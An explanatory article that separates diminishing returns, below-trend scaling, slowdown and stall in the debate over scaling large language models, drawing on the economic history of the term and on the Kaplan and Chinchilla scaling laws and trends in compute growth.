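# Diminishing Returns and Stalled Progress: What the Terms Mean in the Debate over Scaling Large Language Models

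## What is the difference between diminishing returns and a stall?

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Companies have improved them largely by scaling, which means training larger models on more data with more computation. People have long argued about whether scaling is still worthwhile, and much of that argument depends on what "diminishing returns" means.

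Returns diminish when each added unit of an input, say another thousand chips running for a month, improves the model less than the unit before it did. "Slowdown" and "stall" refer to gain per year rather than gain per unit. Diminishing returns alone don't imply either one, because the number of units a company uses in a year can change. If each unit brings half the improvement it did the year before and the company uses four times as many, the model improves twice as much as it did that year.

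People often go from claiming diminishing returns to claiming a stall. In November 2024, Scott Sumner, an economist who blogged at Econlib, discussed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI's next large model, known internally as Orion, had missed its performance target and that three leading AI companies were seeing diminishing returns from their expensive new models. Sumner argued that someone who absorbs ten good economics textbooks knows quite a lot of economics, but would probably not know even twice as much after a hundred more. He then concluded that, if Bloomberg was correct, development was in "a bit of a lull" because of diminishing returns from data. His textbook example concerns the return per book, whereas a lull is a slowdown over time, so his conclusion also requires that the number of books per year was not rising fast enough to make up for the smaller return from each.

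The pseudonymous writer Gwern answered in the comments that returns had diminished from the start, and that developers had measured the decline and used it to design their models. A result worse than the measured decline predicted would be newsworthy. Sumner replied that his own doubts about the pace might have been correct, "but perhaps for the wrong reason".

### What developers scale

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. In pre-training, the first and traditionally the largest stage of training, the developer feeds the network text split into tokens, each a word or part of a word. The network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token slightly more probable. The usual measure of error at this stage is the loss,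 and lower is better. Later stages make the model more useful. In reasoning training, for example, the model works through problems at length, and the training program rewards it when the final answer is correct.

After training the parameters stay fixed. Running the model (inference) means computing one token after another in response to a question or a task.

A developer can increase four quantities: the number of parameters, the amount of data, the compute (number of arithmetic operations) used for training, and the compute used for inference. Training compute depends on the first two. A common rule of thumb puts pre-training at six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 10 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens of text needs about 6 × 10¹⁰ × 2 × 10¹¹ = 1.2 × 10²² operations. Doubling both the parameters and the text quadruples the compute. Inference takes only one or two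 operations per parameter for each token, but the developer must run it for every question from every user, and a model that writes ten times as much working before it answers needs roughly ten times as much compute.

"Returns to scaling" could refer to any of the four. Returns to training on more text might be poor while returns to longer reasoning at inference are excellent.

### What economists mean by it

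The idea of diminishing returns comes from farming. In 1767 Anne Robert Jacques Turgot, a French official who later became finance minister, commented on an essay about taxation. He rejected the assumption, held by the essayist's school of economists, that farm output stood in fixed proportion to farm spending. Mises Daily's *The Brilliance of Turgot* quotes him as writing that "it can never be assumed that double the advances will yield double the product", where "advances" are what the farmer spends before the harvest. In a passage that appears in English in McGraw Hill's *Origin of the Idea*, a companion page to an economics textbook, he compared the soil to a spring loaded with more and more weights. The first weights may do nothing. Then the spring gives way, and after that it stiffens, until a weight that would once have pushed it down an inch barely moves it.

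English writers rediscovered the idea half a century later. *On the Origin of the Theory of Rent in Economics* describes five essays of early 1815, by Thomas Malthus, Edward West, Robert Torrens and others, as a well-known case of simultaneous discovery. David Ricardo based his theory of rent on the idea. In McGraw Hill's summary of the argument, adding labour and capital to a fixed piece of land brings successively smaller increases in output.

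Generations of students learned the version of diminishing returns in Alfred Marshall's *Principles of Economics*, first published in 1890. Marshall imagined a farmer applying labour and capital to a field in equal "doses". In his example, the farmer decides that sending the hoers over the field once more is only just worth it. The extra crop from that last hoeing is the marginal return, which sooner or later falls as the farmer adds more doses.

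Suppose that one worker on a field raises 10 sacks of grain, two raise 18, three raise 24, four raise 28 and five raise 30. The second worker added 8 sacks and the fifth added only 2, so returns are diminishing, but the harvest has grown with every worker. Now suppose a sixth worker arrives, people start trampling the crop, and the total drops to 29. This is a negative return, which is different from a diminishing return and much worse. Turgot recognized this possibility too, writing that spending beyond a maximum would be useless and could even do harm.

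Decreasing returns to scale are different again. Here the farmer increases everything together, land included. Two workers on one field raised 18 sacks, so four workers on two such fields ought to raise 36, since the farmer has simply made a second copy of the farm. If they raise only 33, perhaps because one person can no longer supervise it all, returns to scale are decreasing. In symbols, let output be F(W, A) for W workers and A acres:

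- Returns to labour diminish when one more worker, with A fixed, still raises F but by less than the previous worker did.
- Returns to scale decrease when doubling both W and A less than doubles F.

A farm can have diminishing returns without a stall. If its harvest is F = √(W × A), where W is the number of workers and A is the area of land, doubling the workers alone multiplies the harvest by about 1.4, while doubling both workers and land doubles it.

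The marginal return to an input falls mostly because some other input has become scarce. Argemí (2002), in *Agriculture, Agronomy, and Political Economy*, connects the law of diminishing returns with the work of the chemist Justus von Liebig, who held that a plant cannot develop properly if the soil lacks even one essential mineral. Adding a little of that mineral may then help a great deal, while adding more of the others does little. Gwern's comments at Econlib describe what looks like the same pattern in AI. Text had been the scarce input, and small, cheap models became far better than people in 2020 had expected once developers trained them on much more of it.

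Marshall attached a condition that people often omit when they borrow the phrase: the law holds for a given state of "the arts of agriculture". Better methods can counter the tendency for a time, although he thought it must prevail eventually if demand for food grew without limit. He also noted that Ricardo could not have foreseen the inventions that were about to transform English farming, though history might have led him to give more weight to that possibility. So the law describes returns along one curve and doesn't forecast future harvests, since new methods move the farmer to another curve. Argemí adds that two historians of economics, Joseph Schumpeter and Mark Blaug, saw no decreasing returns to technical change itself, and thinks this is probably true in the long run, though less clearly so in the short run.

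Brue (1993), in *Retrospectives*, concluded that even the people who did most to develop the law of diminishing returns defined it loosely and rarely offered evidence for it. There is still some confusion over who taught it. Argemí follows earlier historians in crediting James Anderson, who wrote in 1777, with the first clear statement of one version, in which farmers move on to worse and worse land. Edwin Cannan, in *The Origin of the Law of Diminishing Returns, 1813-15* (1892), denied that Anderson taught the law at all, because Anderson believed that more labour on the soil would always bring at least a proportionate return. Both can be right, since Cannan was looking for the version about more labour on the same land.

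The term also fits AI only loosely. A developer who enlarges a model without changing the training text is like Turgot's farmer. But developers usually enlarge the model and the data together, which looks more like a question about returns to scale, and they improve their methods at the same time. In arguments about AI, "diminishing returns" covers all of this, and the input people mostly have in mind is total compute.

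### Four separate claims

At least four claims hide behind the talk of AI running out of steam:

- Diminishing returns: each added unit of an input brings a smaller gain than the one before, but the gain stays above zero.
- Below-trend scaling: the gain is smaller than the scaling law predicted. (A scaling law is a formula, fitted to earlier models, that relates a model's error to its parameters, data or compute.)
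- Slowdown: on a stated measure, models improve less per year than they did before.
- Stall: on a stated measure, models do not improve at all over a stated period.

An imaginary company releases one model a year, each trained with four times as much compute as the last. Its models gain 5 points on an open-ended score with every doubling of compute, exactly as the company's scaling law predicted.

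| Year | Training compute (units) | Score | Gain over the year | Gain per added unit of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 40 | – | – |
| 2 | 4 | 50 | 10 | 3.33 |
| 3 | 16 | 60 | 10 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 64 | 70 | 10 | 0.21 |

Returns diminish sharply here. A unit of compute added in the fourth year raises the score by about a sixteenth as much as one added in the second. But the score still rises by 10 points every year, so progress has not slowed, let alone stalled, even though the last column on its own looks like a collapse. The company's scaling law has not failed either.

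The word "doubling" is what makes this hard to see. A constant gain per doubling sounds like a constant return, but the doublings themselves keep growing. Going from 1 unit to 2 costs one unit and brings 5 points. Going from 32 to 64 costs thirty-two units and brings the same 5 points. The score in the table follows S = 40 + 5 log₂ C, where C is compute, and the gain from a small extra amount of compute is the slope of that curve:

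dS/dC = 5 / (C ln 2) ≈ 7.2 / C

The slope is inversely proportional to compute, so it keeps falling but never reaches zero. Returns per unit of compute therefore diminish even when every doubling helps as much as the last, and diminishing returns don't by themselves mean that progress is slowing.

Small changes to the fourth year show that the other claims can be true separately. If the score had been 67 with the same 64 units of compute, that would be below-trend scaling, because the law predicted 70, and also a slowdown, because 7 points is less than 10. If the company could afford only 32 units and scored 65, that would be a slowdown but still on trend, since one doubling brought its usual 5 points. If it bought 256 units and scored 72, the result would be far below the 80 the law predicted, but the 12-point gain would be the largest of any year so far. If the company bought no extra compute,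 changed nothing else and stayed at 60, progress would have stalled, but that would provide no evidence about returns.

The company that could afford only 32 units may have a real counterpart. Gwern pointed out in 2024 that compute grew roughly a hundredfold from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and again from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but that outsiders did not know how large the next step had been. If it was only tenfold, a modest improvement would be expected. Under the table's rule of a constant gain per doubling, a tenfold increase brings exactly half the gain of a hundredfold one.

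### "Walls", "plateaus" and what a claim has to name

Writers use "wall" and "plateau" for all four claims, and sometimes for a fifth idea. The "data wall" that Sumner mentioned is the worry that developers will run out of useful text. A shortage might slow progress, but it describes the supply of text rather than how good the models are.

Gwern's comment at Econlib lists possible explanations for that autumn's rumours. The training run may have broken down, or it may have gone normally but the model learned less than predicted. The data centres may have been too small for the planned increase in compute. The model may have predicted text as well as expected without doing better on tests of knowledge and reasoning, or it may have done better on the tests without users finding it more useful. A headline saying that scaling had hit a wall would fit all of these, but their implications differ.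 Only the model that learned less than predicted is a clear case of below-trend scaling. If the data centres were too small, the scaling law could still hold.

A claim about returns can be checked only if it specifies an input and a measure of output. A claim about slowing or stalling has to specify a measure and a period, and a claim about below-trend scaling also has to specify the prediction that the model missed.

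Whether returns diminish depends on how they are measured. Marshall specified that he measured the farmer's return by the quantity of produce, not by its exchange value. Grain has an obvious unit of quantity, but a test score does not. If someone decided that every 5 points in the table represent a doubling of real ability, the four models would have abilities of 1, 4, 16 and 64, the same numbers as their compute, and the diminishing returns would vanish without any change to the models. Changing the scale can also make a slowdown appear or disappear, but not a stall on a given test, because no scale turns an unchanged score into a gain.

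## Do scaling laws already predict diminishing returns?

Scaling laws do predict diminishing returns. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, the paper that made these laws famous, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) wrote that because their curves are power laws, "there are diminishing returns with increasing scale". In a power law, one quantity varies as another raised to a fixed exponent, and the exponents here are small.

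The loss in these laws is the average of −ln p, measured in nats, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 2.3 nats means the model typically gave that token a probability of about 10%, and a loss of 1.7 nats means about 18%.

Kaplan and colleagues trained Transformers, the network design behind nearly all large language models. Their models had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and learned from between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. With compute well divided between model size and data, the loss followed

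L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

where C is the training compute and C₀ is a constant that they fitted. Doubling the compute multiplies the loss by 2^−0.05, or 0.966, which is a cut of 3.4%. Ten times the compute still leaves 89% of the loss. For parameters alone the exponent was 0.076 and for data alone 0.095. Each doubling takes the same percentage off a number that is already smaller.

They also knew that the trend had to level off, because nobody can predict text perfectly. If someone writes "I left my keys on the", the next word could be "table" or "roof", and more training can't settle which. They estimated that their law for compute would contradict their law for data at about 9 × 10²³ operations, a trillion parameters and a loss of 1.7, though the first two figures could be off by a factor of ten in either direction.

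### The Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put that floor into the formula. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

- N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.
- E is the floor, the loss that an ideal predictor would still have because text is partly unpredictable.
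- A / N^α is the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size.
- B / D^β is the extra loss that comes from training on a limited amount of text.
- A, B, α and β are constants that set how large the two extra terms are and how fast they shrink.

Their values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The last two terms of the formula make up the reducible loss, the part that scaling can remove.

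Given ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues would have made the model 5.5 times larger and the training text only 1.8 times longer. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow in about equal proportion. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same compute budget as an earlier model, Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on a large range of tests, which showed that Gopher had been trained on too little text for its size.

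*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of the dots in a published chart and found that the formula, with its reported values, fitted them badly. The reported margins of error were also too narrow, since achieving them would have taken about 600,000 training runs. Rounding caused part of these problems, and the rest came from a fitting program that stopped too early, as one of the Chinchilla paper's lead authors later confirmed. The re-fit gave E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. These values imply a ratio of around 20 tokens per parameter, which Hoffmann and colleagues used to train Chinchilla, while their published coefficients implied about 70.

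The Chinchilla guidance on dividing compute has held up better than the coefficients. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested how much various disturbances to the data and method change the results, and concluded that the guidance is robust.

### From two inputs to one exponent

The Chinchilla formula has two inputs, model size N and the amount of training text D, but people usually argue about total compute C. Compute is about 6ND, so for a fixed C, a larger model means less text. To write the formula in terms of compute alone, suppose that a developer chooses the N and D that give the lowest loss for a given C.

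1. Replace D with C / (6N), so that the loss depends only on N.
2. Find the N with the lowest loss by setting the derivative to zero. This gives αA / N^α = βB / D^β.
3. The two extra terms therefore keep a fixed ratio to each other as the budget grows, which means that they must shrink at the same rate. That happens when N grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and D grows as C^(α/(α+β)).
4. Put these back into the formula. Both terms now shrink as C^−γ, so

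L(C) = E + K / C^γ, with γ = αβ / (α + β)

where K is a constant. With Chinchilla's published exponents, γ = 0.34 × 0.28 / 0.62 ≈ 0.154. The unrounded exponents, which Besiroglu and colleagues found in the source files of the Chinchilla paper, give 0.155, and their own re-fit gives 0.178. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the same formula to runs on a different collection of web text, with α and β forced to be equal, and its value of 0.353 for both gives 0.176.

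*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) also notes that scaling by Chinchilla's recipe produces an exact power law "by construction". The smooth curve therefore comes from the formula Hoffmann and colleagues chose, and isn't extra evidence that real models will follow that curve.

With an exponent of 0.155, using ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss to 10^−0.155, or 70%, of its previous value. The table uses the unrounded Chinchilla values, and its last column gives the total loss under the 2024 re-fit. The runs at fixed compute budgets used for the fit stopped at 3 × 10²¹ operations, and Chinchilla itself used about 6 × 10²³, so the lower rows are extrapolations.

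| Training compute (operations) | Reducible loss | Total loss | Gain from the last tenfold rise | Total loss, 2024 re-fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 0.602 | 2.295 | – | 2.306 |
| 10²² | 0.421 | 2.115 | 0.18 | 2.141 |
| 10²³ | 0.295 | 1.988 | 0.13 | 2.032 |
| 10²⁴ | 0.207 | 1.900 | 0.09 | 1.960 |
| 10²⁵ | 0.145 | 1.838 | 0.06 | 1.912 |

Each gain is 70% of the one before, although it takes ten times as much additional compute. The gain per added operation therefore falls by a factor of about 14 from one row to the next, but it never reaches zero.

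This is harsher than the imaginary company in the previous section, whose score rose by the same 5 points with every doubling. Here even the gain per doubling shrinks. A developer who multiplied compute by the same factor every year would see the loss fall by less each year, which is a slowdown on that measure even though everything is going exactly to plan. Measured as a share of the reducible loss, the same developer would see no slowdown at all, since each tenfold rise removes the same 30%. (How fast compute really grows, and what a small fall in loss does for a model's abilities, are separate questions.)

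### When only one input grows

The table assumes that parameters and text grow together. If one of them stays fixed, the curve flattens much sooner.

The Chinchilla formula predicts diminishing returns from training a model of fixed size on more text. For a model with 1 billion parameters, it gives a loss of 2.53 with 20 billion tokens, 2.30 with 200 billion, 2.18 with 2 trillion and 2.12 with 20 trillion. Even infinite text would only lower the loss to 2.05, because adding text doesn't reduce the formula's term for limited model size. Training this model on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²³ operations. The same compute could train a model with about 20 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens, for a predicted loss of 1.98, which is below the smaller model's limit.

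Real training can give worse results than this formula suggests. When Kaplan and colleagues trained larger and larger models on the same small set of text, the loss stopped improving and the models began to overfit, learning peculiarities of the training text that don't carry over to new text. They estimated that a model eight times larger needs roughly five times the data to avoid overfitting.

Wiegand, Hrycej and colleagues (2026), in *Is More Data Worth the Cost?*, studied the fixed-model case on a very small scale. They trained a stripped-down model with 2.4 million trainable parameters on nested sets of news articles, ranging from 128 to 131,072 text sequences. Training on about 30% of the text took 32 hours instead of 123 and reached 90% of the accuracy that the model got from all of it. When they gave every set the same number of training steps, the largest sets no longer brought consistent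 improvement.

Wiegand and colleagues blame the limited text and short training rather than the model's size. They calculate from Kaplan's formula that unlimited text would have lowered the loss to 2.96, while a model of unlimited size would have lowered it only to 3.37. Their conclusion about size is shaky because the calculation uses a model size of 40 million parameters, nearly all of which they had frozen before training. With only the 2.4 million trainable parameters, the same formula gives a loss of 3.67 for unlimited text, which would make size the tighter limit. It isn't obvious which count is right for such an unusual model, so the experiment shows that returns diminish when one input grows alone but doesn't show very clearly why.

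Useful text can also become scarce while the token count keeps rising. Chen and colleagues (2025), whose work Wiegand and colleagues summarise, identified a "sub-scaling" regime in which gains slow because the training data are redundant. In the Chinchilla formula, the hundredth retelling of a news story adds as much to D as the first. Suppose that a developer doubles the text, but half of the new text repeats what was already there. The useful text has grown to only 1.5 times its old amount, so the data term falls to 89% of its old value rather than the 82% that the formula predicts for a doubling. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* found a similar effect when developers deliberately train on the same text again. A limited number of passes remains useful, after which the returns drop sharply.

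### Does it take 1,024 times the resources to halve the loss?

Coveney and Succi (2025), in *The wall confronting large language models*, used the small exponents to argue against scaling itself, and Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026) restated and defended the argument in *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*. If the loss falls with an exponent of 0.1, halving it takes 2^(1/0.1) = 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times the resources. They grant that this is formally "wall-free", since they define a wall as a regime where more data make the model worse. But they consider it unsustainable because of the energy it would take. All three approach the question from computational physics, where standard grid methods for approximating an equation have an exponent of about 2 and need only 1.4 times the resources to halve the error. Random-sampling methods, with an exponent of about 0.5, need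 four times the resources and are already considered slow.

The arithmetic is correct and, if anything, understates the compute needed. With Kaplan's exponent of 0.05 for compute, halving the loss would take 2²⁰ times as much compute, or about a million times. The argument's weak point is its choice of loss as the quantity to halve.

In the table, a model trained with 10²¹ operations has a loss of 2.295. Half of that is about 1.15, which is below the floor of 1.69, so no amount of compute could halve the loss. By the Chinchilla formula, a model's total loss can be halved only if it starts above 3.39, which means the model was trained with less than about 10¹⁸ operations, a tiny fraction of what Chinchilla used. Multiplying compute by 1,024, by a million, or by any other factor therefore can't halve the loss of a modern model.

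Halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times the compute with Chinchilla's exponent (2^(1/0.154)), and about 49 times with the re-fit.

One group measured an exponent of 0.05 and another effectively 0.15 on much the same kind of model, partly because the larger exponent applies only to the reducible part of the loss. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveyed the literature and found that nearly every study gets about 0.05 when it fits a power law with no floor. In the formula, the exponent of the total loss at any point equals γ times the reducible share of the loss. That share is 26% at 10²¹ operations, which makes the exponent 0.041, and 11% at 10²⁴, which makes it 0.017. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) also traces part of the disagreement to Kaplan's smaller models and to a narrower way of counting compute, and finds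 that the two results can be roughly reconciled.

Succi and colleagues respond that even a small floor, which they call a "pedestal", matters. They calculate that a pedestal of 1% of the starting loss lowers the effective exponent once a dataset passes about a million units. Real pedestals are much higher, so in their view the small exponents are the ones that matter in practice. This is true of the total loss, but its effective exponent falls because most of the remaining loss is floor, and that doesn't make the reducible part any harder to remove. An effective exponent of zero does not have to mean the method has failed, since a perfect predictor of text would have one too.

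Succi and colleagues also argue from Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan's proposal that the exponent is about 4/d, where d is the number of independent dimensions along which the data vary. Any dataset with more than 40 such dimensions would then have an exponent below 0.1, and Succi and colleagues put the number for language models at around 100. But by the same formula, Chinchilla's exponent of 0.34 for parameters would imply about 12 dimensions. The theory can't be used to choose between the two exponents until someone measures d independently.

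Still, at 90 times the compute for each halving of the reducible loss, three successive halvings would take about 700,000 times the compute. Succi and colleagues are right that nobody can keep halving the loss indefinitely by spending more on the same method. Their claim that the present regime is unsustainable is less well supported, because it also depends on how cheaply developers can get more compute, how much their methods improve, and what each halving is worth, none of which can be determined from the exponent alone.

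### Slowing down within a single training run

The loss also falls more slowly as a single training run goes on, but this slowdown has little to do with whether bigger models are worth building. For *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) trained six models of 14 million to 472 million parameters and also studied two larger open models, OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B. In all eight, the loss fell quickly at first and then, after roughly 4,000 to 6,000 steps, abruptly began to fall much more slowly, which they call loss deceleration. On logarithmic axes, the curve looks like two straight lines with a bend between them.

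Larger models reached a lower loss before the bend in the loss curve and improved faster after it. The 14-million-parameter model reached the bend at a loss of 4.05, and after that, each doubling of the number of training steps cut the loss by only about 0.9%. OLMo-7B reached the bend at a loss of 2.64, and each doubling after that cut the loss by about 3.6%. The models in between follow the same pattern, with a few small exceptions.

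Mircea and colleagues attribute the deceleration to what they call zero-sum learning. Early in training, an adjustment that helps the model predict one piece of text tends to help with others too. Later, an adjustment that improves predictions of some tokens makes predictions of others worse. They found that the share of the change on individual tokens that cancelled out rose from 50% to 95% during deceleration, which on its own cuts the overall improvement tenfold. The changes on individual tokens also became smaller, but this reduced the improvement by a factor of only about 1.5.

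So the returns from training one model for more steps can fall suddenly, while a larger model still improves on a smaller one as the scaling laws describe. Mircea and colleagues suggest that a training method that directly reduced the cancellation might improve models without making them larger, but they leave that for later work.

### What below-trend scaling would look like

Suppose that a developer has trained a model with 10²⁴ operations and reached a loss of 1.900, as in the table. The next model uses 10²⁵, and the formula predicts a loss of 1.838. If the actual loss is 1.87, the gain is only about half of what the law predicted. The developer used ten times as much compute but got the improvement that the law predicts from 2.8 times as much. A problem with the training run might explain one such result. If several well-run models in a row fell short of the law's predictions by a growing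 margin, the scaling law would be failing.

The easiest way to see this is to plot the reducible loss against compute with both axes logarithmic. Taking logarithms of the law gives

log(L − E) = log K − γ log C

which is a straight line that slopes down by γ. Below-trend models sit above the line. Forgetting to subtract E produces a curve that flattens towards the right even when every model is on trend, so a flattening plot of the raw loss is no evidence of trouble. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that different experiments can have different slopes, and treats the law as a local description of the data rather than a universal theorem.

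Developers can sometimes predict a large model's loss very well. According to *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, OpenAI fitted a curve with a floor to models that had used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on an internal collection of code. But *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the Chinchilla formula fits the original data well but predicts less accurately the further one extrapolates from small runs to large ones. Hoffmann and colleagues had seen a hint of this in their own results, where the line of best results curved slightly, so projections from their smallest models differed from projections from larger ones.

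In the table, the original fit and the re-fit differ by 0.01 at 10²¹ operations. At 10²⁵ they differ by 0.07, more than the whole gain from the last tenfold rise in compute. A model trained with 10²⁵ operations that landed exactly on the re-fitted curve would have a loss of 1.912. It would look like a serious disappointment to someone using the original curve, which predicts a lower loss, 1.900, for a tenth of the compute. Outsiders can hardly tell whether a new model is worse than the trend predicts unless they know the developer's own fitted curve, and developers rarely publish those curves for their largest models.

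Even a real shortfall can have several causes. *Coupled Scaling* (2026) argues that a temporary shortage of good data, a problem with the training procedure and a real floor can look alike over a short stretch of the curve, and proposes ways to tell them apart. If longer training restores the old slope, the bottleneck was temporary. If a differently structured approach does better on the same data, the limit lay in the old approach. A real floor becomes more plausible only when several well-chosen approaches level off at the same loss, over a range of compute long enough to confirm that they have levelled off.

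## How can progress continue when each unit of compute buys less?

A scaling law relates loss to compute but doesn't include time, so predicting how fast models will improve also requires knowing how fast compute grows.

### Putting time into the scaling law

In the Chinchilla formula the reducible loss is K / C^γ, and the unrounded coefficients give γ = 0.155. Suppose that a developer starts with compute C₀ and multiplies it by the same factor g every year. After t years the compute is C₀ × g^t, and

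reducible loss = K / (C₀ × g^t)^γ = (K / C₀^γ) × g^(−γt)

The part in brackets is the reducible loss at the start. If compute grows by a constant factor g each year, the reducible loss falls by a constant percentage, 1 − g^(−γ), each year.

If compute grows fivefold a year, the annual fall is 1 − 5^(−0.155), or 22%. Better algorithms add to this. If researchers find a way to reach the same loss with a third of the compute, that has the same effect as tripling the compute. Effective compute is the product of physical compute and these efficiency gains.

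| What grows each year | Growth in effective compute | Annual fall in reducible loss | Time to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute (5×) and algorithms (3×) | 15× | 34% | 1.7 years |
| Compute only | 5× | 22% | 2.8 years |
| Algorithms only | 3× | 16% | 4.1 years |
| Neither | 1× | 0% | never |

All four rows follow the same scaling law, with the same diminishing returns. Progress stalls only if the inputs stop growing, which happens only in the last row.

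In a middle case, the inputs keep growing but not by a constant factor. If a developer adds one unit of compute every year, going from 1 unit to 2 cuts the reducible loss by 10%, while going from 10 to 11 cuts it by 1.5%. Progress therefore gets slower every year.

Even when the percentage reduction stays constant, the raw loss falls by less each year. If compute starts at 10²⁵ operations and grows fivefold a year, the loss falls by 0.032 nats in the first year, 0.025 in the second and 0.019 in the third.

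### How fast the inputs are growing

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. The largest training run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. In the formula, the annual fall in reducible loss varies only from 19% at 4x growth to 24% at 6x.

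Recent compute figures are less certain than older ones because the leading companies have stopped publishing details. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), Epoch sometimes infers a model's compute from its benchmark scores by comparing it with models whose compute is known. Such an estimate can't be used as evidence of how much compute improves benchmark scores, because it already depends on an assumption about that relationship.

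Algorithmic progress is harder still to measure. Researchers usually calculate it as whatever improvement the growth in compute doesn't explain, so any error in the compute estimate ends up in it. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collect the main estimates:

- Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) put progress in pre-training at 3x a year.
- Parker Whitfill and colleagues (2025) put progress at 3.5x a year for the whole process of making a model, including the stages after pre-training.
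- Ho (2026) puts the whole process at 10x a year.
- *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives 1.5x a year for small pre-training runs and 2.5x for runs at the frontier.

For example, they mention that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, which works out to about 2.5x a year.

With compute growing 5x a year, an algorithmic gain of 1.5x a year gives an annual fall of 27%, and a gain of 10x gives a fall of 45%. The 45% figure is only a rough guide, because some of the 10x gain comes from later training stages that improve a model's answers without making it better at predicting text.

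Benchmarks offer a rough check on these numbers. Epoch combines many of them into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Cunningham and colleagues use a slope of about 6.5 ECI points for every 2.7-fold increase in compute, or 4.5 points per doubling. On that slope, growth of 5x a year should raise the ECI by about 10 points a year, and growth of 15x by about 18. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the actual rise at 14 points a year since the introduction of reasoning models, which would correspond to effective compute growing nearly 9x a year. The estimates agree roughly, though not exactly.

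### Does scaling need repeated efficiency doublings?

Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, argues that diminishing returns are best understood as a rising burden of energy and time. He separates the arithmetic that a model's design calls for, which he names logical compute, from the physical resources that it takes to carry it out:

energy used = logical compute / efficiency

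Efficiency here covers better chips, lower-precision arithmetic, designs that use only part of the network for each token, and software that keeps the chips busy. Halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times the logical compute, which requires about 90 times the energy if efficiency stays where it is, but no extra energy if efficiency doubles six and a half times in the meantime.

Lu then asks what happens if the physical budget is the same every year and efficiency doubles d times a year. Compute accumulates, and the share of the original reducible loss that remains after t years is

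[1 + (2^(dt) − 1) / (d ln 2)]^(−γ)

Lu's illustration uses an exponent of 0.063. Over ten years, the reducible loss falls by 25% with one doubling every two years and by 14% with no doublings. With Chinchilla's exponent of 0.155, it falls by 50% and 31% respectively. Lu doesn't claim to know the real rate. He cites an estimate for image recognition that implies 0.75 doublings a year, and a fall in the price of running language models that implies about 4.1. He notes that the two aren't directly comparable.

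The case with no doublings looks better than it should because Lu adds up compute over the years, as though a developer were training one model forever. A developer who starts a new model each year with the same budget and efficiency gets the same compute each time, so progress stalls, as the last row of the table shows.

The word "requires" is also too strong for recent years. Stanford HAI reports that leading chips do about ten times as much computation per watt as those of a decade ago. That is a gain of about 1.26x a year, far below the 5x annual growth in training compute. It also reports that between the third quarters of 2024 and 2025, the total computing capacity of the world's AI chips grew 3.3x, while the power capacity to run them grew about 2.7x. Most of the growth in computing capacity therefore came from building more hardware, which Lu accepts as part of the answer. His conclusion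 holds once budgets stop growing, so the next question is how long they can keep growing.

### Time, chips, money and power

Developers have scaled training compute partly by running training for longer. Epoch AI finds that frontier runs have lengthened by about 1.4x a year since 2020. It also argues that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, and that on current trends developers will reach that limit around 2027, with a 90% interval of 2025 to 2029. If nothing replaced this source of growth, training compute would grow about 3.6x a year instead of 5x. With algorithms still improving 3x a year, the annual fall in reducible loss would shrink from 34% to 31%. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips at once.

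Chips are the tighter constraint. According to Epoch's trends page, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5x a year, half the rate at which frontier training compute has grown. The leading companies can increase their compute faster than the supply grows for a while by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have done this. It also reports that the top developers still don't control a lot of the world's AI compute, and that they could hold a much larger share within a few years. After that, their growth would depend much more directly on total chip production.

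If this happens and training compute grows only 2.5x a year, then with 3x from algorithms, effective compute grows 7.5x a year and the reducible loss falls 27% a year. That would be clearly slower than 34%, but far from a stall.

Chip production could speed up, but Epoch points out that spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year and that further acceleration would require dramatic economic changes. If that spending doubled every year, it would pass $100 trillion, roughly the size of today's world economy, within seven years. So spending must eventually grow much more slowly than it has, although this arithmetic doesn't determine when. AI could raise the limit by making the economy grow faster.

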